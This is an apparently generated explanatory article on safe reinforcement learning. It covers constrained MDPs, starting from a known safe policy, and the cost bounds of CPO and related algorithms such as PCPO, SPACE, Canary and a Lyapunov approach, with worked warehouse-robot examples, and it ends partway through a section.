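# Safe reinforcement learning that explores within cost limits around a known safe policy

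## What it means to explore within a cost limit from a safe starting policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and observing the results. Some of the things it tries can break equipment or hurt people. Researchers in safe exploration look for ways to let an agent learn by trial while keeping the harm under a fixed limit throughout. One family of methods starts from a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that engineers already know to be safe. These methods measure harm separately from success and let the agent try only behaviour whose harm can be bounded in advance. They share a mathematical model and a general procedure but differ in how they define what the agent may try.

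### The task and the budget

A robot that delivers parcels in a warehouse is always in some state, which includes its position, its speed and what is around it. When it takes an action, such as turning or speeding up, it enters a new state that depends partly on chance. A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action the robot receives a reward $r$, a number that measures progress, here one point per parcel. This set-up is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

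Rewards that come later usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a parcel three steps away is worth 0.73 of a point. The agent seeks the policy with the largest expected total,

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the expectation averages over chance in both the policy and the world. Tasks that end after a fixed time, such as one warehouse shift, can do without discounting. A single run from start to finish is an episode.

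At first the agent does not know how the world will respond to its actions, so it has to explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an overview of research problems in preventing machine learning accidents, describes exploration as taking actions that do not seem ideal given current information but help the agent learn about its environment. With common methods, the agent occasionally acts at random or treats untried actions as if they were good, without trying to avoid danger. An agent that explores this way only loses some points in a video game, but it could crash a robot helicopter.

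A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a model that most authors take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds a cost $c$ to every step as a measure of harm, and a budget $d$ for the expected total:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

With a budget, the designer states directly how much harm is tolerable. If the designer instead subtracted a penalty from the reward, they would have to guess how many parcels are worth one collision. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) adds that keeping cost separate from reward prevents an agent from earning a high reward by harmful means.

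Suppose the warehouse allows an average of at most 0.1 collisions per shift. The robot delivers 6 parcels a shift with 0.02 expected collisions if it takes a slow corridor, and 11 parcels with 0.42 expected collisions if it takes the loading yard. The corridor policy is under the budget by a margin of 0.08, while the yard policy is far over it. If the robot must pick one route for a whole shift, the best permitted policy chooses at random, taking the yard with probability 0.2. It delivers 7 parcels per shift on average, with 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.1 expected collisions. More generally, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) point out in *DOPE* that a CMDP may have no deterministic optimal policy.

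### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

An engineer who had those figures could calculate the policy without any driving. The learning agent does not know the yard's figure of 0.42, and the obvious way to learn it is to drive through the yard.

Safe exploration requires every policy the agent runs during training to meet the cost limit, whereas many researchers require this only of the final policy. If $\pi_n$ is the policy that the agent runs in episode $n$, then $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$ must hold for every $n$. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) calls this requirement the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general. Few methods met it when Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compiled *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Among the methods in their table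 that learn by interaction under a limit on expected total cost, most have no safety guarantee, several have one only after learning has converged, and only DOPE, an algorithm for small finite problems, has one that covers training.

Researchers treat reward less strictly than cost because a slow shift does no damage. They record the loss as regret, the total reward that the agent gives up compared with always running the best safe policy. A robot that keeps to the corridor for 100 shifts stays within the cost limit but has a regret of 100 parcels.

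The stricter demand matters when the agent learns on the real system. A crash in a simulator does no damage, and Yang and colleagues accept that training there removes the need for safe exploration. But perfect simulators are rare in robotics and driving, so an agent that keeps learning after deployment still encounters situations outside the region known to be safe.

### Why the agent needs a safe start

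An agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment cannot guarantee safety throughout learning. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), who use the example of a rover on unfamiliar Martian terrain, explain in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that the agent cannot certify any state as safe at time zero, so nothing constrains its first action. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe the same obstacle as the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two actions brings unlimited reward, the other brings unlimited harm, and the agent can tell them apart only by trying them. No algorithm can do better than guess, because the agent has no information about which action is which before it acts.

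The usual remedy is to start from a safe baseline policy $\pi_0$ whose expected cost is below the budget. Bura and colleagues call this assumption necessary because which policies are safe depends on how the environment behaves, which the agent has yet to learn. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) makes the same assumption and names two practical sources for such a policy, imitation of expert demonstrations and a preliminary round of training that pushes cost under the threshold. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also allow for an imperfect simulator as a source, provided its error can be bounded. Preliminary training may itself begin over the limit, so it has to take place where exceeding the limit does little harm.

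The baseline's expected cost must also be below the limit, to leave some slack for exploration. Suppose the robot halts after any collision, so that no route can cost more than 1 per shift. It could then try an unknown route with probability $q$ and otherwise keep to the corridor. In the worst case the expected cost is $0.02(1-q)+q$, which is within 0.1 if $q$ is at most 0.08/0.98, or about one shift in twelve. If the corridor cost exactly 0.1, $q$ would have to be zero and the robot could never try anything new. Liaw and Plaut point out that much of the earlier theory makes these two assumptions, bounded harm per step and a known amount of slack.

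Starting from a known safe policy allows stronger safety guarantees. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) show that an agent with a known, strictly safe policy can avoid violations altogether with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If such a policy exists but is unknown, their guarantee is only that the violation stays bounded. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) find a similar difference in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study of robot training. Any violation stays below a small estimation error throughout if the starting policy is safe, whereas with an unsafe start the violation begins at full size and then decays towards that error.

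An agent that starts from a safe policy may still learn nothing. In Liaw and Plaut's model, an agent either abstains, which is always safe but teaches it nothing, or commits to a policy that works well in familiar situations. They prove that if every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss per round shrinks to zero. Methods that explore beyond known states therefore assume some link between known and unknown states, most often that similar states behave alike.

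### Limits on the average, on every run and on every state

The one-in-twelve rule keeps the average cost within the limit even if every trip on the unknown route ends in a collision. Whether that counts as safe depends on what the limit applies to.

An expected-cost limit lets a policy balance rare, catastrophic failures against many safe runs (*SteinGate*, 2026). In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy that runs for 100 episodes under a budget of 25. Ninety episodes cost nothing and ten cost 100 each. The mean is 10, well within the budget, yet one episode in ten costs four times the budget. The policy would still meet the limit if a quarter of its episodes cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, because the mean would be 25.

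Trained policies show the gap too. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks and found that the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the ordinary test of mean cost would have rejected them. But on one task, policies from constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method that limits how far each update may move the policy, passed that test with a mean cost of 19 against a budget of 25, while their worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

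Researchers have proposed stricter limits to address this. Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations, and four of the conditions they discuss show how much these limits vary. Here $\delta$ is a tolerated probability and $\xi$ is a threshold for a single step.

| What the limit applies to | Condition | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $J_c(\pi)\le d$ | At most 0.1 collisions a shift on average |
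| Chance of any harm in a run | $P(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe})\le\delta$ | A collision on at most, say, 5 shifts in 100 |
| Total cost of every run | $P(\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le d)=1$ | No collisions at all, since 0.1 leaves no room for one |
| Every step | $P(c(s_t,a_t)\le\xi)=1$ for all $t$ | Never above the speed limit, at any moment |

These conditions overlap but are not interchangeable. If the cost counts unsafe steps, the chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of them, so holding that number to 0.05 also holds the chance to 5%. Limiting the chance does not limit the expected number in the same way. A robot that enters a forbidden area on one shift in fifty, and then spends 50 steps there, has a 2% chance of an unsafe step per shift but an expected count of 1. A cap on expected cost can therefore guarantee a cap on the chance of harm, but it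 also rules out some policies that would have met the cap on chance. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter limits also tend to reduce reward, and they leave the choice to the application. For example, a suitable limit on scratched parcels would differ from one on injured workers.

Limiting the total cost of every run means that no step may cost more than what remains of the budget, which the agent can track as it acts.

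Many proofs in this field concern expected cost, so a policy that respects the limit can still have very bad runs. The guarantee on expected cost can also fail, because the agent's data may be unrepresentative. A typical theorem therefore holds "with probability at least $1-\delta$". With $\delta$ at 0.05, the theorem allows up to a 5% chance that some policy breaks the limit during training.

### Three meanings of neighbourhood

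Engineers often prevent disasters by hand-coding exceptions to the learned policy. The 2016 overview by Amodei and colleagues gives the example of a robot helicopter with a fixed collision-avoidance routine that takes over near the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. For an agent that runs a power grid, the list of possible failures may be too long to write down.

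"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes several more general approaches. In "bounded exploration", the agent can explore freely within a part of the state space that designers know is safe, where even the worst action does limited or recoverable harm. For example, a quadcopter can experiment high above the ground because a human or another policy has time to rescue it. With a model of the environment, the agent can also check beforehand whether an action would take it out of the safe region. "Trusted policy oversight" needs a trusted policy as well as a model, and it restricts exploration to actions from which the trusted policy could recover. A dive is acceptable as long as the trusted policy can pull out of it in time. A third approach builds a baseline policy from demonstrations and limits how far exploration strays from it. The paper only sketches these research directions, drawing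 partly on existing work, and offers no new algorithm or proof.

All three keep the agent near something safe, but "near" means something different in each, and the later methods fall into similar groups.

In one group of methods, the neighbourhood consists of policies close to the current one. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action, and the policies within a fixed distance form a trust region. Staying close limits how much the expected cost can rise in one update. If we can prove that no policy in the trust region has an expected cost more than 0.03 above the corridor policy's, then all of them fit within the robot's margin of 0.08. CPO uses such a region. Other methods set no fixed distance and instead choose each update's direction so that the estimated cost stays within the budget.

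In other work, the neighbourhood is a certified set of policies or states that the data so far show to be safe with high probability. Murali and colleagues build theirs from a limit on how fast safety can change across terrain. Suppose the rover's measurements show that one spot has a safety score of at least 0.8, where the threshold is 0.5, and the score cannot change by more than 0.1 per metre. Then every point within three metres qualifies, including points the rover has never visited. The agent uses pessimistic estimates to decide where it may go and optimistic ones to choose the measurements most likely to enlarge the set.

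The remaining meaning is closest to trusted policy oversight. Here the neighbourhood consists of recoverable situations, from which a known policy can still return to safety or finish within the budget. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) defined safety in terms of the ability to return in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Standard exploration theory assumes that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, but they objected that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration took place. Later methods use recoverability as a fallback rule, so the baseline takes over when the learning policy's next action might break the budget. Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER algorithm adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of the cost still to come, and hands over to the baseline if the sum reaches $d$.

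A policy can satisfy one of these meanings without satisfying another. Changing a single turn in the baseline may send the robot off a loading dock. There may also be ample data to support a policy that looks nothing like the baseline. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) points out that an agent can get stuck in a state that is safe in itself but offers no safe action. For this reason, Murali and colleagues combine two of the ideas and add a state to the certified set only if the rover can also reach it safely and come back.

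### The shared loop

Whatever the neighbourhood, the methods follow much the same cycle:

1. Start safe. The agent begins with the baseline policy, or in a set of states that someone already knows to be safe.
2. Act inside the region. It runs only policies or actions that the current region permits, and records states, rewards and costs.
3. Learn. It uses the records to improve its policy, its estimates of cost or its model of the environment.
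4. Redraw the region around the new policy or the new estimates.
5. Repeat until further data would change little.

Redrawing has different effects in different methods. A trust region moves with the policy and need not grow, while a certified set grows as uncertainty falls. Vignola and colleagues, for example, require a policy to meet the cost limit in every model in a sample of plausible world models, which becomes easier as the models become more alike. With a fallback rule, better estimates let the learning policy keep control for longer before the baseline takes over.

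Yang and colleagues describe the growth as a feedback loop between the region and the model, each of which limits the other. A larger region yields data over a wider area, which makes the model more accurate, and a more accurate model justifies a larger region. The process stops when neither can improve the other. Some safe ground may still lie outside the region at that point. For example, an agent that keeps to the rules will never drive a good route if it can only reach that route by crossing an unsafe strip of floor.

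## Proofs that limit how much one small policy change can raise costs

Before a robot switches to a new policy, it needs an estimate of what that policy will cost, but all its data come from the policy it is running now. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) therefore makes only small changes to the policy at each update, within a trust region. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proves a limit on how far the true cost of a slightly changed policy can exceed a prediction made from the old policy's data. On that basis, it presents CPO as the first general-purpose method for training neural network policies that nearly meets the cost limit at every update. However, the excess that the proof allows can be much larger than the cost limit itself.

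### Comparing the costs of two policies

The proof starts from an identity that Achiam and colleagues take from Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). The identity needs two definitions.

Let $V_c^\pi(s)$ be the expected total cost from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$, and let $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$ be the same total if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The cost advantage, $A_c^\pi(s,a)=Q_c^\pi(s,a)-V_c^\pi(s)$, is the extra expected cost of deviating from $\pi$ for a single step, so a positive cost advantage is bad despite its name. In every state, the advantage averages zero over actions drawn from $\pi$.

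The discounted state distribution, written $\rho_\pi$ here to keep it apart from the budget $d$, gives the share of time that a policy spends in each state, with later steps counting for less:

$$\rho_\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, however different, the identity is

$$J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

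To see why it holds, we can write the advantage at step $t$ as the cost of that step, plus $\gamma V_c^\pi(s_{t+1})$, minus $V_c^\pi(s_t)$, and add these advantages up along a run of the new policy, weighting each by $\gamma^t$. The weighted step costs add up to the new policy's total cost. Each step adds a $V$ term that the next step subtracts, so only $-V_c^\pi(s_0)$ remains, which on average is minus the old policy's total cost. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ undoes the scaling in $\rho$.

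The agent cannot use the identity directly, because the right-hand side averages over states that the new policy would visit. CPO replaces $\rho_{\pi'}$ with $\rho_\pi$, the distribution the agent has data on. The agent can then predict the new policy's cost from old records by giving more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often.

A small example shows what this substitution leaves out. Suppose a robot starts in a corridor and, at every step, goes to the yard with probability $p$ and to the corridor otherwise, wherever it is. Staying in the yard for another step costs 1, and every other move costs 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, the expected total cost is $9p^2$. Changing the policy from $p=0.1$ to $p=0.2$ raises the cost from 0.09 to 0.36, an increase of 0.27. The table gives the quantities in the identity.

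| | Corridor | Yard |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost advantage of the new policy's actions | 0.009 | 0.109 |
| Share of discounted time under the old policy | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Share of discounted time under the new policy | 0.82 | 0.18 |

With the new policy's shares, the identity gives the correct value, $10\times(0.82\times0.009+0.18\times0.109)=0.27$. With the old shares, it gives only 0.18. The second prediction includes the cost of more visits to the yard and of lingering more on each of the old visits, but it leaves out the extra lingering on the extra visits. The missing part is $9\times(0.2-0.1)^2=0.09$. It grows with the square of the change, so a change half as large would leave out only a quarter as much. The prediction is therefore reliable only for small changes.

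### From the identity to a bound

The prediction error is exactly $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s (\rho_{\pi'}(s)-\rho_\pi(s))\,\bar A(s)$, where $\bar A(s)$ is the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in state $s$. Achiam and colleagues bound this error in two steps.

The proofs first replace $\bar A(s)$ in every state with its largest absolute value over all states, $\epsilon=\max_s|\bar A(s)|$. The remaining factor is the total difference between the two state distributions.

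Second, they limit that difference by how differently the two policies choose actions. Their measure is the total variation distance $D_{TV}$, which is half the sum of the differences between the two policies' action probabilities in a state. They prove that

$$\sum_s|\rho_{\pi'}(s)-\rho_\pi(s)|\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big].$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ covers the possibility that one different choice alters everything afterwards, as when a robot takes a turning and never comes back.

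Together, the two moves give the cost bound, which is Corollary 2 in the paper:

$$J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\Big[A_c^\pi(s,a)+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the prediction from old data, and the second is a penalty for changing the policy. In the yard example, the two policies differ by 0.1 in each state and $\epsilon$ is 0.109, so the penalty is 1.96, whereas the true error was 0.09. Most of this gap exists because a different choice in the example affects only the robot's next position, while the proof must allow for an effect that lasts for the rest of the run.

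Kakade and Langford had already proved a bound of this kind for reward. In their method, the new policy follows the old policy with probability $1-\alpha$ and a greedier one with probability $\alpha$, and the penalty in the bound shrinks roughly with $\alpha^2$. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Pirotta et al., 2013) and *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman et al., 2015) extended the result beyond policies mixed in this way, with penalties based on the largest distance between the old and new policies in any state. Achiam and colleagues tightened these bounds by replacing the largest distance with an average over the states that the old policy visits. The agent can estimate that average from its own records.

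Trust-region methods limit the KL divergence, so a last step converts one distance into the other. A standard inequality states that $D_{TV}$ is at most $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. Suppose the trust region contains the policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_k$ is at most $\delta$. (In the previous section $\delta$ was a tolerated probability; here it is the radius of the trust region.) If the agent picks from this region a policy $\pi_{k+1}$ whose predicted cost is within the budget $d$, then

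$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\epsilon$ is again the new policy's largest cost advantage in any state, averaged over its actions and measured against $\pi_k$. The fraction on the right is the worst-case violation.

### One update

A neural network policy has thousands of parameters or more, so the agent cannot search the trust region exactly. CPO instead uses simpler approximations that are accurate near the current policy.

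1. The agent runs the current policy and records what happens. In the original experiments each update used 50,000 or 100,000 steps of experience.
2. From the records it estimates the policy's total cost, the reward and cost advantages, and three quantities that describe small changes to the parameters: the direction $g$ in which reward rises fastest, the direction $b$ in which cost rises fastest, and a matrix $H$ that converts a parameter change into a KL divergence.
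3. It looks for the parameter change $x$ that solves
$$\max_x\; g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad b^\top x\le d-J_c(\pi_k)\quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12 x^\top Hx\le\delta.$$
The first condition keeps the predicted rise in cost within the current margin, and the second keeps the new policy inside the trust region.
4. It checks the proposed change with a line search. If the recorded data indicate that the full step breaks either condition, the agent tries shorter and shorter steps in the same direction until one passes.

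The problem in step 3 has a solution of the form $x=\frac1\lambda H^{-1}(g-\nu b)$, where $\nu$ sets how heavily the step is penalized for raising cost. This weight is zero when the cost limit does not restrict the step, and otherwise just large enough to keep the predicted cost within the limit. CPO recalculates $\nu$ at every update. Older primal-dual methods adjust it gradually, raising it after the policy has exceeded the limit and lowering it again later, so their guarantee covers only the policy they converge to.

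The line search corrects errors from the straight-line approximations in step 3, but it cannot correct the error in the yard example, because the agent checks the new policy using the old records instead of running it.

Sometimes the current policy is already so far over the budget that no policy in the trust region has an acceptable predicted cost. CPO then ignores reward and takes the largest step the trust region allows in the direction that lowers cost most efficiently,

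$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

followed by another line search. Suppose a policy is 0.05 over the budget and one step can cut the predicted cost by at most 0.02. Two of these steps bring it to 0.03 and then 0.01 over, and an ordinary update can do the rest. Meanwhile the agent has run two more policies that exceed the limit, which safe exploration forbids.

To make such episodes less likely, Achiam and colleagues also add a safety factor to the cost signal. In most of their experiments, this factor is a second network's estimate of the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within a set number of steps. The agent must therefore keep an overestimate of the cost within the budget.

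### What the bound guarantees

Achiam and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.01. The worst-case violation then depends heavily on the discount factor, as the table shows. The last two columns assume that each step costs at most 1, so the total cost cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ whatever the agent does.

| Discount factor | Worst-case violation | Largest possible total cost | Value of $\epsilon$ beyond which the bound is useless |
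|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $12.7\,\epsilon$ | 10 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | $1{,}400\,\epsilon$ | 100 | 0.071 |
| 0.995 | $5{,}600\,\epsilon$ | 200 | 0.036 |

The last row uses the discount factor from the paper's experiments. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had a cost budget of 10. If the new policy's actions had an average cost advantage ($\epsilon$) of only 0.01 in the worst state, the proof would allow that policy a total cost of about 66. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.04, the proof would allow a higher total cost than the robot could incur.

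The bound still ties the worst case to the step size, so a designer who cuts $\delta$ to a quarter at least halves the allowed excess if $\epsilon$ does not grow. In practice $\epsilon$ usually shrinks too, because it is zero when the two policies are identical. The excess also does not build up from one update to the next, because the algorithm chooses each ordinary update to keep the predicted cost within $d$, starting from a fresh estimate of the current cost. Every ordinary update therefore has the same form of guarantee.

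But the bound does not keep the agent within its cost limit. An update may use up the whole margin, and then any underestimate of the new policy's cost puts it over the limit. The agent also can't calculate the bound beforehand, because $\epsilon$ is a maximum over all states, including those it has never visited. The trust region limits only the average change over visited states, so a policy can stay inside it and still behave very differently in states the old policy rarely visited. The bound covers ordinary updates but not the cost-reducing steps. It also assumes that the agent knows the current policy's cost and advantages exactly, but in practice the agent estimates them from a limited number of runs.

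Achiam and colleagues describe a stricter update that would keep every policy within the budget if the estimates were exact. The agent adds the penalty for changing the policy to the predicted cost and requires the sum to stay below $d$. From a safe starting policy this problem always has a solution, because the agent can keep its current policy. However, the update allows only very small steps. For a policy with a margin of 0.08, a discount factor of 0.99 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, even a change with no predicted effect on cost would fit within the margin only if $\delta$ were below about 0.0000003, some 30,000 times smaller than the value in the experiments. A smaller $\epsilon$ would relax this somewhat, but Achiam and colleagues judged the steps too small to be practical. CPO drops the penalty, which makes learning faster but means that an update may violate the budget.

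### Drift from the starting policy

CPO centres the trust region on the new policy after each update, so the policy can eventually move far from the starting policy.

Suppose a robot can choose between two equally safe aisles and takes the left one 10% of the time. With $\delta$ at 0.01, one update can raise this to about 14.5%. The next can raise it to nearly 20%, and after 13 updates the robot could take the left aisle almost 90% of the time. The KL divergence between its final and first policies would be about 1.7, more than 170 times the limit for a single update.

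Drift is useful when the best policy is far from the baseline, as it often is. But it also means that the baseline's known safety protects the agent only at the beginning. By the hundredth update, the argument that the agent is safe depends on cost estimates from the ninety-ninth policy, and no longer on the engineers' check of the original corridor policy.

The starting policy can also be too deterministic. If it never takes a certain action, any policy that sometimes does has an infinite KL divergence from it and lies outside every trust region around it. CPO therefore needs a starting policy that already varies its actions somewhat. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020) similarly warn in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* that an agent may never explore if it starts from a baseline with too little randomness.

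Their own algorithm, SPACE, keeps a fixed baseline in play throughout training. The baseline might come from a human demonstration or from a controller built for an earlier task, and they do not assume that it meets the cost limit. Each update has three stages:

1. The agent takes a step that improves reward, inside a trust region around its current policy and without regard to cost.
2. It moves to the nearest policy within a certain distance of the baseline. The distance is the expected discounted sum of the KL divergences along a run.
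3. It moves again, to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the budget.

The cost stage comes last because the baseline may be unsafe, so moving towards it can raise cost. The permitted distance from the baseline starts small and grows whenever the latest policy had a higher cost or a lower reward than the one before. If the baseline breaks the cost limit, the region around it may at first contain no safe policy. Yang, Rosca and colleagues prove that the region will overlap the safe set and reach its edge if the permitted distance grows enough, and the growth needed depends on the square of the gap between the current cost and the limit. Reaching the edge matters even when the baseline is safe, because the policy with the highest reward often has a cost equal to the limit.

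In SPACE, staying close to the baseline mainly speeds up learning, and the baseline's influence weakens as the region around it widens. Safety depends on the third stage, which predicts costs from the current policy's data, as CPO does. The convergence proof covers only a simplified problem in which the safe set and the region around the baseline are both convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. This assumption may not hold for neural network policies.

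### Projecting back onto the budget

SPACE extends PCPO, an earlier algorithm that uses only SPACE's first and third stages. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCPO to address CPO's difficulty with policies that are already over the limit. The agent first takes the best step for reward, then projects the result onto the safe set, which means choosing the closest policy with an acceptable predicted cost. The same formula applies whether or not the current policy is safe, so PCPO needs neither a separate recovery step nor a line search.

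If the current policy is safe, PCPO has the same worst-case violation as CPO, because projecting two policies onto the safe set never moves them further apart under the method's approximations. Projection doesn't change the current policy, which is already in the set, so the new policy ends up no further from it than it was after the reward step.

If the current policy is unsafe, the projection may have to move it outside the trust region. In the bound, $\delta+\alpha b_+^2$ then replaces $\delta$, where $b_+$ is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the budget and $\alpha$ reflects how large a policy change is needed to lower cost. If the additional term is 0.03 and $\delta$ is 0.01, the worst-case violation doubles. PCPO returns to the predicted safe set in one update, where CPO might need several, but the larger update makes the prediction less reliable. An agent that starts from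 a safe policy gains less from using PCPO instead of CPO, since its first update has the same guarantee under both.

### Limiting the chance of an expensive run

Even a perfect version of CPO would control only the average cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) adapts CPO to limit the probability that a single run exceeds the budget, which is known in finance as a value-at-risk constraint. Its algorithm, Canary, uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the total cost, which every run with a cost helps to estimate. If the agent instead counted the recorded runs that exceeded the budget, very few runs would be informative when the tolerated probability is 2%.

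Canary relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. If the mean is below the budget, the chance of exceeding it is at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+(d-\mu)^2)$. To keep this figure to a tolerated probability $q$, the policy needs

$$d-\mu\ \ge\ \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac1q-1}.$$

For a tolerance of 2%, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the budget. In the earlier example, a policy's runs cost either 0 or 100, with a mean of 10 against a budget of 25. The standard deviation is 30, so Cantelli's inequality shows only that at most 80% of runs exceed the budget, although the true figure is 10%. The condition therefore rejects many policies that meet the tolerance, and Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that this can reduce reward.

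CPO's prediction method only works for quantities that are sums of per-step terms, and the variance of the total cost isn't one. Canary adds the cost so far to the agent's state, which lets the square of the total be written as such a sum. The agent can then predict the square from old data in the same way as the mean. If no policy in the trust region satisfies both conditions, the agent first brings the mean within the budget, then reduces the variance.

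The resulting bound contains the same factor as CPO's, $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. Tangri and Calliess point out that the bound grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and that, like CPO's, it leaves out estimation errors. They did not discount costs in their main experiments, which means $\gamma$ was 1. The formula gives no finite limit at that value, so the bound does not explain how the algorithm behaved in those experiments.

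### Reducing cost by a guaranteed share

If any harm is unacceptable, the budget is zero, so even a harmless policy has no margin for its cost to rise. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that CPO tends to get stuck here. CPO's recovery steps reduce cost without regard to the task until the agent does something harmless that achieves little, such as standing still. Getting better at the task may then require a temporary rise in cost, which CPO does not permit.

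At each update, the algorithm requires only a fixed share $\beta$ of the largest cost reduction available inside the trust region, 75% in the main experiments. It can use the rest of the step to gain reward. In practice, it calculates the best step for cost and the best step for reward, and blends them.

Suppose the cost step would lower cost by 0.10 and the reward step would raise it by 0.05. The agent must lower cost by 0.075, so it combines five parts of the cost step with one part of the reward step. When $\beta$ is 100%, the rule becomes the same as CPO's, including its recovery steps.

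In the idealised version of the algorithm, cost never rises from one policy to the next. For the practical version, Kanwar and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small step in the blended direction lowers cost whenever cost can still be lowered locally, again assuming exact estimates. But every policy along the way may be over the budget. The method approaches zero cost from an unsafe start and does not apply directly to budgets above zero. An agent that starts from a zero-cost baseline would gain little from it, because there is no cost left to reduce and the idealised rule then forbids any rise, which makes it the same as CPO's.

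In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) also have the agent approach the safe set gradually. They consider this more stable than projection early in training, when the agent does not yet know where the limits lie. In each update, the agent first solves a simplified problem in which the policy need not be a neural network and the solution is guaranteed to be closer to the safe set. It then trains the network to imitate that solution. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had earlier split the update similarly, into a convex optimisation problem and supervised learning.

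Mattick and colleagues prove that incremental methods of this kind converge to the safe set. This is weaker than guaranteeing that every policy along the way is safe. If each update halved the excess, a robot that started with the yard policy, 0.32 collisions per shift over its budget, would still be 0.04 over after three updates. For an agent that already has a safe policy, a guarantee that it never leaves the safe set is more useful. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, pursue this by reshaping the trust region to contain only safe policies.

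## Proofs for methods that keep every update inside the cost limit

A CPO update can use up the whole margin below the cost limit, and the agent is then safe only if it predicted the cost correctly. Other methods define the permitted region so that it contains only safe policies. One way is to give each state an allowance for future cost. Others use a distance between policies that becomes infinite at the limit, a bonus for keeping a margin, or a rule that shortens each update until it is safe. If the agent knew the costs exactly and started from a safe policy, each of these methods would keep every policy within the limit. A learning agent has only estimates, which weaken some of the guarantees more than others.

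### An allowance for every state

In control theory, a Lyapunov function gives each state of a system a number, such as its energy, that falls as the system runs. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use such a function to limit future cost. They consider tasks that end within a fixed number of steps, so they do not need discounting. Their function $L$ is never negative, equals zero once the task is over, and meets two conditions:

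$$c(s)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[L(s')]\le L(s)\ \text{ in every state } s,\qquad L(s_0)\le d.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the safe baseline, $s_0$ is the starting state and $s'$ is the state after $s$. We can think of $L(s)$ as an allowance for all cost from $s$ onward. The cost of the current step plus the expected allowance in the next state must not exceed the current allowance.

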